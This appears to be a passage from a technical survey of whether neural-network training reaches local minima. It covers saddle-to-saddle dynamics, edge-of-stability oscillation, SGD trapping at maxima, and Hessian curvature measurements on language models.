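Their main assumption is that S reveals every hidden direction at once, which excludes targets where some directions become visible only after training has found others. Whether S does so also depends on the loss function. In one experiment, the target was a sum of two degree-4 Hermite polynomials in different inputs. With the squared loss, S averages to zero for this target, and no neuron aligned with either relevant input even at 80 examples per input dimension. With the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, alignment appeared at about 20 examples per dimension. The experiment measured only the best-aligned neuron,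 so it doesn't show that the network found both directions.

### Many features and a smooth loss curve

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, study targets with a growing number of hidden directions. The target is a sum

f(x) = Σₚ aₚ σ(vₚ · x)

with perpendicular directions vₚ and strengths a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ …. The activation σ is even and has an information exponent of at least 4. Unlike the proofs that split training into phases, theirs updates everything at once with the squared loss. Each student neuron has an output weight equal to the square of its length, so one vector controls both its direction and its strength.

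For a Hermite polynomial of degree 4, the squared overlap q between a neuron and its feature follows dq/dt ≈ 8aₚq² while it is small, so

q(t) = 1 / (1/q(0) − 8aₚt)

If q starts at 0.001 and aₚ = 1, the feature emerges after about 125 units of time. When 90% of that time has passed, q is only 0.01. A feature half as strong takes twice as long. Once a neuron has matched its feature, that feature no longer contributes to the error, and the remaining neurons can match other features.

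The loss curve combines these sudden drops. If aₚ is proportional to 1/p, training finds the pth feature at a time proportional to p, and the remaining features contribute a loss proportional to 1/p. The loss therefore falls like 1/t. For aₚ proportional to p^(−β) with β > 1/2, it falls like t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the network runs out of neurons. Ren and colleagues prove this power law, and simulations with 1,024 features came close to the predicted relation between loss and computation.

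The guarantee covers a finite period of training. If the theorem tracks only the strongest features, that period ends around when the network has found the last of them. The other neurons are then still almost zero, and the network is close to a saddle, because growing an unused neuron towards one of the missing features would reduce the loss. So a network that is passing many saddles can produce a smoothly falling loss curve, and a slow stretch of the curve does not necessarily mean that a minimum is near.

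The result improves on earlier work, in which the required width grew exponentially with the ratio between the strongest and weakest features. Here the student needs only slightly more neurons than there are features to find. The number of features may grow with d, but only as a small power of d. The number of steps still grows like d^(k−1) for information exponent k.

### From one saddle to the next

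The leap exponent suggests that training moves from saddle to saddle, staying near each until it learns the next group of inputs. Abbe and colleagues prove that training learns the groups in order for nested products, where each term contains all the variables of the one before and adds a leap of at least 2. They estimate the time spent at each saddle less precisely. If a leap of 2 precedes a leap of 4, the proof with a constant step size allows about d² steps for the first leap. A larger initial step size reduces this to about d. In their experiments, ordinary training seemed to achieve the faster rate without this adjustment, and they could not explain why.

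*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) describes the same movement for deeper homogeneous networks trained on a fixed data set. If an L-layer ReLU network starts with small weights of size δ, its output is of order δᴸ. This is negligible, so the errors hardly change and the weights follow the gradient of the correlation between output and labels. For L ≥ 3, the weights stay small for a time of order 1/δ^(L−2) while their direction converges.

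If the correlation is positive, each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms in the limiting direction, so either both norms are zero or neither is. In experiments, both were usually zero for most neurons. Earlier work by Kumar and Haupt shows that when the weights leave the origin, they approach a saddle at which neurons whose weights are zero in the limiting direction still have zero weights.

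The new theorem shows that if gradient flow starts close enough to a saddle of this type, it stays nearby for a long time, and the weights of the absent neurons remain small while converging in direction. The same thing happened at the origin, except that these neurons now respond to the error left by the active ones.

In experiments, gradient descent left the saddle and approached another with the same structure, but this has not been proved. A proof of the whole sequence would have to show that each escape ends close enough to the next saddle for the argument to apply again. Kumar and Haupt call this an open problem, especially for deeper networks. They used the pattern to design a training method that adds neurons in stages and minimizes the loss after each addition.

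### Smooth targets can still take too long

Hidden structure of this kind is what keeps the number of steps manageable. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, show that smoothness alone is not enough. They consider targets on the d-dimensional unit cube with r continuous derivatives, where r is less than d/2. For two-layer networks with the mean-field scaling and common activations, they prove that some such target prevents the population loss from falling faster than

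t^(−4r/(d−2r))

More precisely, for any faster power law, the loss exceeds every multiple of it at some arbitrarily late times.

The proof compares how fast the weights can grow with how large they must be to approximate the target. As in Wojtowytsch's argument, the average squared weight grows at most linearly with time under gradient flow. This average bounds a norm that measures how complicated a function the network can compute. Na and Yang construct a target for which the squared error of networks with norm κ falls no faster than about κ^(−4r/(d−2r)). Since the norm grows at most linearly with time t, replacing κ by t gives the bound.

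With 100 inputs and one derivative, the exponent is about 0.04, so halving the loss can take about 24 million times as long. With ten derivatives, the exponent is 0.5, and the bound requires only four times as long. The bound holds for every width and sample size, so adding neurons or data does not help. However, it is a worst-case result about targets constructed to be difficult, and it does not show how often practical targets behave this way. It also does not apply to deeper networks.

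### Where the proofs stop

The closest result for ordinary gradient descent on multi-index targets is by Montanari and Wang (2026), as Zhang and colleagues describe it. With a number of examples proportional to d, Montanari and Wang determine the exact threshold at which a two-layer network begins to find the first hard direction. They do not show that the network finds all the directions or reaches a small error. The full conjecture about the leap exponent also concerns ordinary training, but Abbe and colleagues prove only a modified version for particular families of targets.

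There is also a gap for features that interact. Ren and colleagues can handle many features because the features are perpendicular and have no linear or quadratic part, so the neurons hardly affect each other. ReLU features have both a linear and a quadratic part. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* follows the full dynamics for ReLU features with two neurons and says that even common small models are not yet completely understood.

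Nearly all of these calculations assume Gaussian inputs or independent inputs of 1 and −1. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that their result extends to other distributions if each hidden direction combines many inputs, since a sum of many small contributions is approximately Gaussian. The conjecture would not cover a target that depends on three individual pixels, and it does not address strong correlations between inputs.

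Proofs for deep networks and attention layers are less complete. Abbe and colleagues saw the predicted kind of plateau in five-layer networks with skip connections, but their theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer. They also found that a deeper network fitted the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ faster than a two-layer network, although both found the relevant inputs quickly. They left the reason for this difference as an open question. For attention, the conditional theorem of Petit and colleagues does not give the number of steps the layer needs to find the right features.

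## Experiments on small networks: where training stops

The theorems do not cover most networks that people train, but experiments can test whether training reaches a local minimum in some of them. In a small network, researchers can compute the gradient on the whole training set and estimate the curvature of the loss throughout a run. These experiments show that finite steps and small batches can each keep the parameters from settling at a local minimum, even when the loss curve looks flat.

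### Steps too large for every minimum

Gradient flow takes the two-parameter network, with loss (uv − 1)²/2, to a global minimum from almost every start, but gradient descent may not. With step size η, gradient descent overshoots a minimum by more at each step if the minimum's sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian) is above 2/η. In this example the sharpness is u² + v², which is at least 2 because uv = 1 at every minimum. If η is above 1, the sharpness of every minimum therefore exceeds 2/η.

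*Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) used the stable manifold argument to show that gradient descent fails to converge from almost every starting point if every critical point is either this sharp or a strict saddle, and if the update map meets a condition that holds in this example. With η = 1.1, a run that starts near (1, 1) ends up alternating forever between u = v ≈ 1.116, where the loss is 0.030, and u = v ≈ 0.815, where it is 0.057.

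With a step size below 1, some minima are stable, and the oscillation can carry a run to one of them. Each step multiplies u² − v², which gradient flow would conserve, by

1 − η²(uv − 1)²

Moderate oscillations therefore shrink the difference between u² and v², and minima with a smaller difference are flatter. For example, when η = 0.5, minima with sharpness below 4 are stable. Starting from (2.2, 0.5), gradient flow would end at a minimum with sharpness 5.0. Gradient descent from the same point overshoots that minimum by a growing amount, and the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.44 in seven steps. By then the difference between u² and v² has shrunk enough for the oscillation to die out, and the run converges to a minimum near (1.59, 0.63) with sharpness 2.9.

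### The edge of stability

Larger networks show similar behaviour for much of training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used the full training set at every step, so there was no batch noise. With a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost continuously until the network classified 99% of the images correctly, but stayed below the threshold of 600.

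With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and after about 215 more steps the loss spiked. The run recovered, though on a quadratic loss it would have diverged. From then on, the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 while the loss fell unevenly. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

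In another run, the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off near 300. So the step size had caused the earlier plateau, and the network had not reached a region where the loss stops getting sharper.

Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional architectures, a small transformer trained on text, and deep linear networks. Avoiding it can take many more steps. For a VGG network (a standard convolutional image classifier) trained on all of CIFAR-10, the sharpness along an approximate gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training with a step size small enough to stay stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16.

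Sharpness rises much less, however, in shallow or very wide networks and on easy data sets. With the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes, it often falls near the end of training. In the two-class case, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This curvature falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A run can therefore become stable late in training, but the weights may then keep growing, as in the linear classifiers that Soudry and colleagues studied.

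The edge of stability undermines a step in many convergence proofs. Absil and colleagues' argument, for instance, covers gradient descent when the curvature along its path stays below 2/η by a fixed margin. At the edge of stability, the curvature has no such margin, and some updates raise the loss.

The oscillation also means that the gradient can be large even when the loss is low. In a direction with curvature 200, an offset of 0.01 from the bottom of the valley adds only 0.01 to the loss but produces a gradient of size 2.

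### Why the runs do not settle or diverge

Ahn and colleagues give two reasons why training may find no stable minimum nearby. One is that the sharpness tends to rise above 2/η. The other applies to networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient of the unpenalized loss is perpendicular to those weights. Weight decay adds a term that points along the weights, which the perpendicular gradient cannot cancel, so the penalized loss has no critical point unless those weights are zero.

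In practice, programmers add a small constant ε to the denominator in a normalization layer to avoid dividing by zero. Critical points can then exist, but according to Ahn and colleagues, the sharpness at those points is of order 1/ε, which is far too high for an ordinary step size.

One proposed explanation for why training doesn't diverge is that some activation functions flatten the loss away from its minima. The loss (θ₁ tanh θ₂)², for example, is zero wherever θ₂ = 0, and its sharpness there is 2θ₁². Gradient descent started at θ₁ = 13, where the sharpness is 338, with a step size that is stable only up to a sharpness of 150. It oscillated along the valley until it reached a minimum with sharpness of about 150, at θ₁ ≈ 8.7. Without the tanh, it diverged. The same contrast appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10 images.

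However, activation functions cannot be the whole explanation, because the two-parameter network has none, and neither do the deep linear networks that Cohen and colleagues trained at the edge of stability.

A more general explanation uses third derivatives. Suppose the parameters oscillate around a point w along the sharpest direction q, with offset x. If S is the sharpness at w, the gradient at w + xq is approximately

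∇L + xSq + (x²/2)∇S

The middle term averages out because x keeps changing sign, but the last term does not, since x² is never negative. The last term moves the parameters towards lower sharpness, and does so more strongly when the oscillations are larger. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the sharpness can rise again.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average over these cycles to obtain a smooth path, the central flow. With a single direction at the edge and time measured as the number of steps times η, it follows

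dw/dt = −∇L − (σ²/2)∇S

Here σ² is the average of x². It is zero while S is below 2/η, and when S reaches that threshold, σ² takes the value that stops S from rising further. In experiments on several architectures, the central flow closely predicted the averaged path of full-batch gradient descent over long periods. The loss along the central flow falls steadily, while the measured loss also includes a contribution from the oscillations, which changes over time.

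Cohen, Damian and colleagues derive their flow informally. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, obtains the same flow as a limit. He writes the loss as g + εh, where g has a valley of minima, h slopes along the valley, and ε tends to zero. The oscillation then occurs from one step to the next, the sharpness rises and falls over on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these scales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. Berthier describes the calculation as formal rather than rigorous. It also assumes that the averaged path never enters the region where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and he notes artificial examples where this fails.

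The central flow can stop where the gradient of the loss is not zero, because it stops wherever ∇L and (σ²/2)∇S cancel. Such a point can have the lowest loss among nearby points with sharpness at most 2/η, a limit set by the step size η, without being a local minimum of the loss, because a slightly sharper point next to it has a lower loss.

Berthier's simplest example shows this. The loss is (x + y)x²/2 − ε(x + y), and the sharpness in the valley at x = 0 is y. The loss falls as y increases, so gradient flow along the valley would increase y indefinitely. Gradient descent with η = 0.3 instead keeps y near 2/η ≈ 6.67. Each step changes y by η(ε − x²/2), so y stops rising on average once the mean of x² reaches 2ε. The loss has no critical point near where the run ends.

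Other runs do converge to a minimum, as in the tanh example. So a run that spends much of training at the edge of stability may or may not end at a local minimum.

### When the loss levels off but the gradient does not vanish

Small batches can stop the loss from falling even if the step size is below the stability threshold. Let g be the gradient on a random batch and c a suitable average of the curvature along g. One step then changes the loss by about

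−η‖∇L‖² + (η²/2) · c · (average of ‖g‖²)

on average. The loss levels off when the two terms cancel. If the batches still disagree about which way to move, ‖g‖² does not shrink to zero, and the balance can occur at a gradient well above zero. Ahn and colleagues derived an exact version of this relation and found that it closely matched training on CIFAR-10.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues looked for this behaviour in larger networks. They trained ResNet-101, a deep convolutional network, on the photograph collection ImageNet with the standard schedule, which divides the step size by ten every 30 epochs. At each step size, the loss levelled off, but the gradient stayed roughly the same size.

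Several other explanations failed. The gradient did not vanish with constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 either, and the smaller steps led to larger gradients. The run at 0.01 was extended to 300 epochs but made no clear progress after about epoch 50. The kinks of ReLU were not responsible, because a transformer without kinks showed the same effect on text. Sampling error was not responsible either. The estimated size of the gradient fell from 2.68 on the smallest sample of images to 0.70 on about 160,000, but the last few doublings hardly changed it.

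The exception was a ResNet that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, where the gradient did go to zero. That network could fit its training data, and once every example has a loss near zero, different batches no longer push the weights in different directions. They conclude that the usual theory may still describe small networks that fit all their data, but not large ones that don't.

One proposal is to study the distribution of the weights over time instead of their limit. A distribution is invariant if a weight vector drawn from it has the same distribution after one more step of training. For example, the weights of the two-parameter network alternate between two points. The distribution that gives each point probability one half is invariant, because a training step only swaps the points. The average loss and average gradient under this distribution are constant, although the loss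 and the gradient themselves do not converge during the run.

Zhang and colleagues consider fully connected networks trained with weight decay, small enough initial weights and a small enough step size. They prove that the expected change in the loss per step, averaged over the first n steps, shrinks like 1/√n. This follows mostly from the assumptions keeping the weights bounded. The changes over n steps add up to the difference between the first loss and the last, because the intermediate losses cancel. Dividing this bounded difference by n gives an average that shrinks as n grows for any bounded run, including one that oscillates widely.

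The theorem therefore shows that the loss cannot keep rising or falling at a steady rate, but not that it settles or that it is low. The time average of the loss might not have a limit, because in some bounded systems with continuous update rules such averages never converge. Zhang and colleagues prove only that the distribution of past weights approaches an invariant distribution along some subsequence of times. They leave open whether gradient descent can also produce time averages that never converge.

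Training from different starting points may also lead to different invariant distributions. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) explains that time averages from two random starts generally need not agree. Some properties of the function the network computes can still have the same long-run distribution from every start.

The invariant distribution helps explain why cutting the step size lowers a loss that has levelled off. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the weights follow an invariant distribution with a nonzero gradient, one step with a sufficiently smaller step size lowers the expected loss. As η decreases, the term in the formula above that raises the loss shrinks faster (with η²) than the term that lowers it (with η).

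### Convergence to a local maximum

Noise can also keep the parameters at a point that gradient descent would leave. In *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) constructed an example with a single weight w. The loss on one data point is xw²/2, where x is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average loss is −w²/4, which has its maximum at w = 0.

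A step on a single example multiplies w by 1 − ηx. With η = 1, this factor is 0 or 3 with equal probability. After ten steps, w has grown by a factor of 59,049 with probability 1/1,024 and is otherwise 0. The average of w therefore grows about 58-fold, and a proof based only on that average would imply that training escapes the maximum, even though almost every run is exactly at it.

Training can converge to the maximum even when neither factor is exactly zero. Since the factors multiply, log|w| changes by log|1 − ηx| at each step, and w converges to zero if the average of this logarithm is negative. In this example, the average is negative when η is between 0.5 and about 1.28, and training escapes the maximum when η is below 0.5. With η = 0.8, the factors are 0.2 and 2.6, whose product is 0.52, so w shrinks by almost half over a typical pair of steps.

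Ziyin and colleagues also added a term w⁴/4, which creates two minima at w ≈ ±0.71. In simulations with η = 0.8, the runs still gathered at the maximum, including many that started close to a minimum.

The example works because the batch gradient is proportional to w, so the noise disappears at the maximum, as it does at the saddle of the two-parameter network. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of saddle in a small network, those where the neuron's weights are zero and those where they are not, and finds that they behave very differently under stochastic training.

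Ziyin and colleagues saw similar trapping in a network with one hidden neuron that computes w₂(w₁x)². The only input was x = 1, and its label was randomly −1 or 2, so no parameter setting could fit both labels. With a step size of 0.001, training reached the global minima, where the loss is 2.25. With a step size of 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the saddle w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the loss is 2.5. Every second derivative of the loss is zero at this saddle, so it is non-strict, and the theorems on strict saddles would not rule out convergence to it even without noise.

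These are minimal examples, as Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't show how often training larger networks ends at a maximum or a saddle. But they rule out the claim that batch noise always helps training leave such points.

### Curvature during a plateau

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained a transformer with about 600,000 parameters to memorize a table and measured the signs of its Hessian eigenvalues. The table paired each six-character string B with K different four-character answers, and a two-character selector z determined which answer was correct. A network that ignores z can reach a loss no lower than log K, which it achieves by giving each of the K answers the same probability.

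Training reached this loss within a few hundred steps. For K = 20, the loss then stayed near log 20 ≈ 3.0 for several thousand steps before dropping almost to zero. A representative measurement on this plateau gave a largest eigenvalue of about 2.8 and a smallest of about −0.005, so the loss curved slightly downward in at least one direction. Judging by the loss curve alone, one could mistake the plateau for the end of training. After the drop, the smallest eigenvalue was about +0.0001. Sahasrabudhe interprets the plateau as a saddle and the point reached after the drop as the run's first local minimum.

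The negative value is the stronger evidence. Sahasrabudhe estimated the eigenvalues by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until one eigenvector dominates. The curvature along any direction is an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue, so if the method finds a direction with curvature −0.005, the smallest eigenvalue is at most −0.005, whether or not the iteration has converged.

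A small positive value proves much less, because the method may have missed a direction of negative curvature. To find the smallest eigenvalue this way, one usually first subtracts the largest eigenvalue from all the others. If the largest is 2.8, an eigenvalue of −0.005 becomes −2.805 and an eigenvalue of zero becomes −2.8. After 50 iterations, the number Sahasrabudhe used, the negative direction would have grown only about 9% more than the flat one, which is far too little to single it out in a network with many nearly flat directions. Even 200 iterations, the most in the robustness checks, would give a difference of only about 43%.

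The true smallest eigenvalue also cannot be positive. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every character changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the loss is constant in those directions. The estimate of +0.0001 can show that the search found no clear downward curvature, but not that the point is a strict local minimum. The loss is better evidence that little improvement remained, since it was close to zero and cannot be negative.

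Negative curvature on the plateau does not establish that the network was at a saddle, because a point on an ordinary slope can have negative curvature too. At a saddle the gradient must also be zero, and the network may only have been near such a point. Sahasrabudhe also estimated the curvature from batches of 512 examples, not the full data set of 20,000, although the signs stayed the same for batches of 256 to 2,048.

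Noise seemed to prolong the plateau. Raising the step size from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened it from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 0.005 the network never left it. Sahasrabudhe suggests that noise pushes the parameters mostly along the sharp directions, which don't lead out of the plateau. The evidence from batch size is weaker. Compared with batches of 128, batches of 32 needed 1.8 times as many examples to leave the plateau, but batches of 512 also needed more, 1.25 times as many. Most of these comparisons used a single random seed, and the plateau's length typically varied by about 30% between repeated runs.

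### Searches that miss the critical points

One can search for a critical point directly, for example by minimizing ‖∇L‖², rather than waiting for training to reach one. Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, found that such searches often end at points where the gradient is not zero. The gradient of ‖∇L‖²/2 is H∇L, where H is the Hessian. This is zero at a critical point, but also wherever H maps a nonzero gradient to zero. Frye and colleagues call the neighbourhoods of points of this second kind gradient-flat regions.

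The function x + x³/3 shows the problem in one dimension. Its slope is 1 + x², so a search for the smallest slope ends at x = 0. The second derivative is zero there, but the slope is 1, and the function has no critical points.

A search for critical points of a network's loss may stop where the gradient is small but not zero, and such a point is easy to mistake for a critical point found with limited precision. Frye and colleagues therefore urge caution about earlier studies that counted negative eigenvalues at supposed critical points. Dauphin and colleagues' evidence that saddles outnumber minima came partly from such a search.

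## Measurements on large networks

A local minimum requires a zero gradient and no downward curvature. Researchers can now test both conditions on language models with hundreds of millions of parameters, and less precisely on some much larger ones. Most of the pre-training runs they have examined fail at least one condition.

### Measuring curvature without the Hessian

The Hessian of a network with 787 million parameters has about 6 × 10¹⁷ entries, far too many to store. But algorithms for finding eigenvalues only need to multiply the Hessian H by chosen vectors. For a fixed vector v, the product ∇L · v is a single number, and its gradient with respect to the parameters is Hv, so software that computes gradients can also compute Hv. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* that this takes about three times as much computation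 as an ordinary gradient.

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, instead compare the gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / (2ε)

This takes two gradient evaluations and suits models whose parameters must be split across many processors. The curvature changes between the two points if ε is too large, and rounding errors dominate if ε is too small, because the two gradients nearly cancel. On a model with 160 million parameters, the largest eigenvalues stood out for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

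Approximations that need less computation often ignore how layers interact. When Granziol and Juarev ignored these interactions in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the error was on average 94% as large as the correct product.

Power iteration, which Sahasrabudhe used, keeps only the latest product. The Lanczos method combines all the vectors produced so far and finds the most extreme curvature in the space they span. After m steps it gives m estimated eigenvalues, and the highest and lowest usually approach the true extremes much faster than power iteration does. Repeating it from random starting vectors gives an estimate of how all the eigenvalues are distributed. Rounding errors can produce duplicate estimates of the same eigenvalue unless the program repeatedly makes the vectors perpendicular again, which requires storing them all.

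As with power iteration, a negative estimate after even a few steps proves, up to numerical error, that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, but the Hessian may still have one when none of the estimates are negative.

### How sampling affects the sign

These calculations use the loss on a sample of examples, and the loss on a small sample can have negative curvature even where the loss on the full data has none. Suppose there are two parameters and two equally likely batches. On one batch the curvatures along the two axes are 3 and −1, and on the other they are −1 and 3. The average loss has curvature 1 in every direction, but each batch has an eigenvalue of −1. In general, the lowest eigenvalue on a random batch is on average no higher than the lowest on the full data, because each batch's lowest eigenvalue is the curvature in whichever direction is lowest for that batch.

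The effect can be large in practice. Cai and colleagues ran Lanczos on ten batches at the same point in training. Across batches, the directions of highest curvature nearly agreed, but those of lowest curvature were almost perpendicular, and the lowest eigenvalues varied widely. The same bias applies to Sahasrabudhe's measurements, although their signs did not depend on the batch size.

To estimate the lowest eigenvalue λ of the average Hessian, Cai and colleagues draw a fresh batch for every multiplication. With H_B for the Hessian on that batch, they repeat

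x ← x − s(H_B + cI)x

where s is a small step and c is a trial amount of added upward curvature. Averaged over batches, each step multiplies x by I − s(H + cI). The part of x along the lowest eigenvector therefore grows if λ + c is negative, and does not grow otherwise. The program checks whether x exceeds a fixed length and adjusts c by repeated halving of the search interval. The smallest c that passes the test is the estimate of −λ.

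This procedure cannot certify a minimum. As written, it always returns a negative λ, because it reports a positive c even when no added curvature is needed. Differences between batches can also make x grow, which lowers the estimate further. The accuracy guarantee applies only if a negative eigenvalue exists. The size of the estimate therefore matters more than its sign, and the estimate needs support from other evidence.

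### Negative curvature during pre-training

Cai and colleagues trained GPT-style language models with 43, 104, 344 and 787 million parameters, mostly on the web text collection FineWeb. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) from over 100 runs. They measured the curvature on text not used in any training run, so the results estimate the curvature of the population loss. They left out about 6% of the sequences in this text, because words that a model has rarely seen can distort the curvature.

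The runs used AdamW, which scales the step for each parameter separately, so Cai and colleagues rescaled the Hessian to match. Rescaling changes the size of the eigenvalues but not how many are negative. They also added the weight decay coefficient of about 0.1 to each eigenvalue, which is negligible here. A clearly negative eigenvalue after both adjustments therefore implies that the ordinary Hessian has a negative eigenvalue too.

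After the warm-up phase, in which the step size rises to its peak, the strongest downward curvature was usually at most a tenth of the strongest upward curvature. In one set of runs with the smallest model, the lowest rescaled eigenvalue was about −850 while the step size was constant, and its absolute value was about 0.09 times the largest eigenvalue. Once the step size had fallen below half its peak, the lowest eigenvalue was between −540 and −56, and its absolute value was at most 0.03 times the largest.

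The detailed results are less uniform than the abstract's claim that this pattern is always present. For the three larger models at the three smallest peak step sizes, 79 of 90 checkpoints met the criterion of a negative eigenvalue and a ratio of at most 0.1. Fewer did at larger step sizes. The estimated eigenvalue was always negative, so the checkpoints that failed did so because their ratio was too high, which makes them look even less like minima than those that passed.

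Cai and colleagues ran simulations that support the negative sign of the estimated λ. They replaced the loss around a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and continued training on the approximation. The runs diverged at every step size. When they added upward curvature equal to the estimated −λ, which was about 408 at one checkpoint, the runs stayed bounded at small enough step sizes.

A checkpoint with a negative eigenvalue is not a local minimum, but it is not necessarily a saddle either, as on Sahasrabudhe's plateau. The ratio compares only the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so it shows that the strongest upward curvature is much greater than the strongest downward curvature, but not how many directions curve downward.

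Even this comparatively weak downward curvature could quickly move a run far away if it persisted over a long enough distance. The smallest model trained best with a step size of 0.004. With that step size and a momentum of 0.9, a constant curvature of −850 would multiply an offset by about 1.7 per step, or by more than 200 in ten steps. Training remained stable, so the curvature must change over a short distance. Most of these runs also trained near the edge of stability, except with small batches or after large cuts in step size.

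The three larger models trained on only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Models that train for longer may end with weaker negative curvature.

### Evidence from larger models

Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectrum of an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters and found very large negative eigenvalues. They ran only ten Lanczos steps, which give at most ten points from a spectrum of about 120 billion eigenvalues, and did not reorthogonalize the Lanczos vectors. The small number of steps alone is no reason to doubt the negative sign. The choice of data is a bigger problem. They measured the loss on 64-token sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, without knowing what data the model was trained on. A local minimum of the model's training loss could easily have negative curvature on a different loss.

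Sampling error is also hard to judge, because Granziol and Juarev lacked the resources to repeat the test with different amounts of text. On the model with 160 million parameters, using 30 times as much data hardly changed the overall spectrum, but that does not establish the sign of the lowest eigenvalues in the larger model. They describe the plot as only indicative. They interpret the negative eigenvalues as evidence that directions of steep descent remain, but steepness depends on the gradient, which a Hessian spectrum does not show.

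In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) use critical sharpness, a measure that takes less computation. It is two divided by the smallest step size at which moving in the direction of the next training update raises the loss. Finding this step size usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no Hessian products.

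In saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, critical sharpness fell early in training and then rose through the final stage. This suggests that the parameters had not settled, although changes in the update direction also affect critical sharpness.

Critical sharpness gives no information about the lowest eigenvalue. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the squared gradient lies along each eigenvector. If 90% lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100 and 10% along one with eigenvalue −10, the average is 89, which does not show that one of the eigenvalues is negative.

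### Fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning adapts a trained network to a narrower task. LoRA, a common method, keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained such an update for one matrix of the language model MPNet-base. The task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

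In the 24-dimensional space where curvature was measured, all runs started with eight negative eigenvalues. By the end of training, an average of 1.67 remained at rank 4, and none remained at ranks 64, 128 or 256. In a second comparison, at rank 16, training examples were grouped by the gradients they produce. Runs on a balanced mix of groups ended with no negative eigenvalues, while runs on moderately and heavily unbalanced mixes ended with averages of 3.00 and 4.33.

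The runs without negative eigenvalues may still not have reached a local minimum, because the test covered only 24 dimensions and the matrix has about 590,000 entries. The negative eigenvalues are also hard to interpret, because they describe changes to the full matrix and a rank-4 update cannot move freely in all of those directions. The runs on unbalanced data may have been closer to a minimum of their own training loss than the measurements suggest, since Zhang and colleagues measured every run on the same 1,536 examples.

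### Gradients that do not shrink

Before these curvature measurements, *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) had tested whether the gradient goes to zero. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on ImageNet and computed the gradient over the full training set after each epoch. The gradient grew while the loss fell. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, they estimated the gradient from 100,000 examples at a time, and it hardly shrank even though training was still making progress. The gradient did shrink for ResNet-18 on the smaller CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT trained with AdamW.

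The ImageNet result agrees with what Zhang, Li and colleagues found in 2022 for the larger ResNet-101. The gradient can rise while the loss falls if the sharpness increases. In a direction with curvature S, an offset that adds q to the loss has a gradient of √(2Sq). If S grows 16-fold while q halves, the gradient almost triples. Tran and colleagues also tracked how quickly the gradient changed from one step to the next, a rough measure of sharpness. On ImageNet this measure rose whenever the step size fell.

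In another test, they computed the gradient on a fresh batch after each step. In almost every neural network they trained, the loss at the new point was, on average, rising in the direction of the step just taken, so the steps were overshooting, as if the parameters were bouncing between the walls of a valley. GPT-2 was an exception on one data set, but it showed the same pattern once they shuffled the data.

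### Why large runs stop

The runs in these studies ended after a planned amount of training. Tran and colleagues trained GPT-2 and BERT for one million steps, which was less than one full pass through the data set. Cai and colleagues trained their three larger models on 20 tokens per parameter. None of the published schedules includes a test for a small gradient or for the absence of negative curvature.

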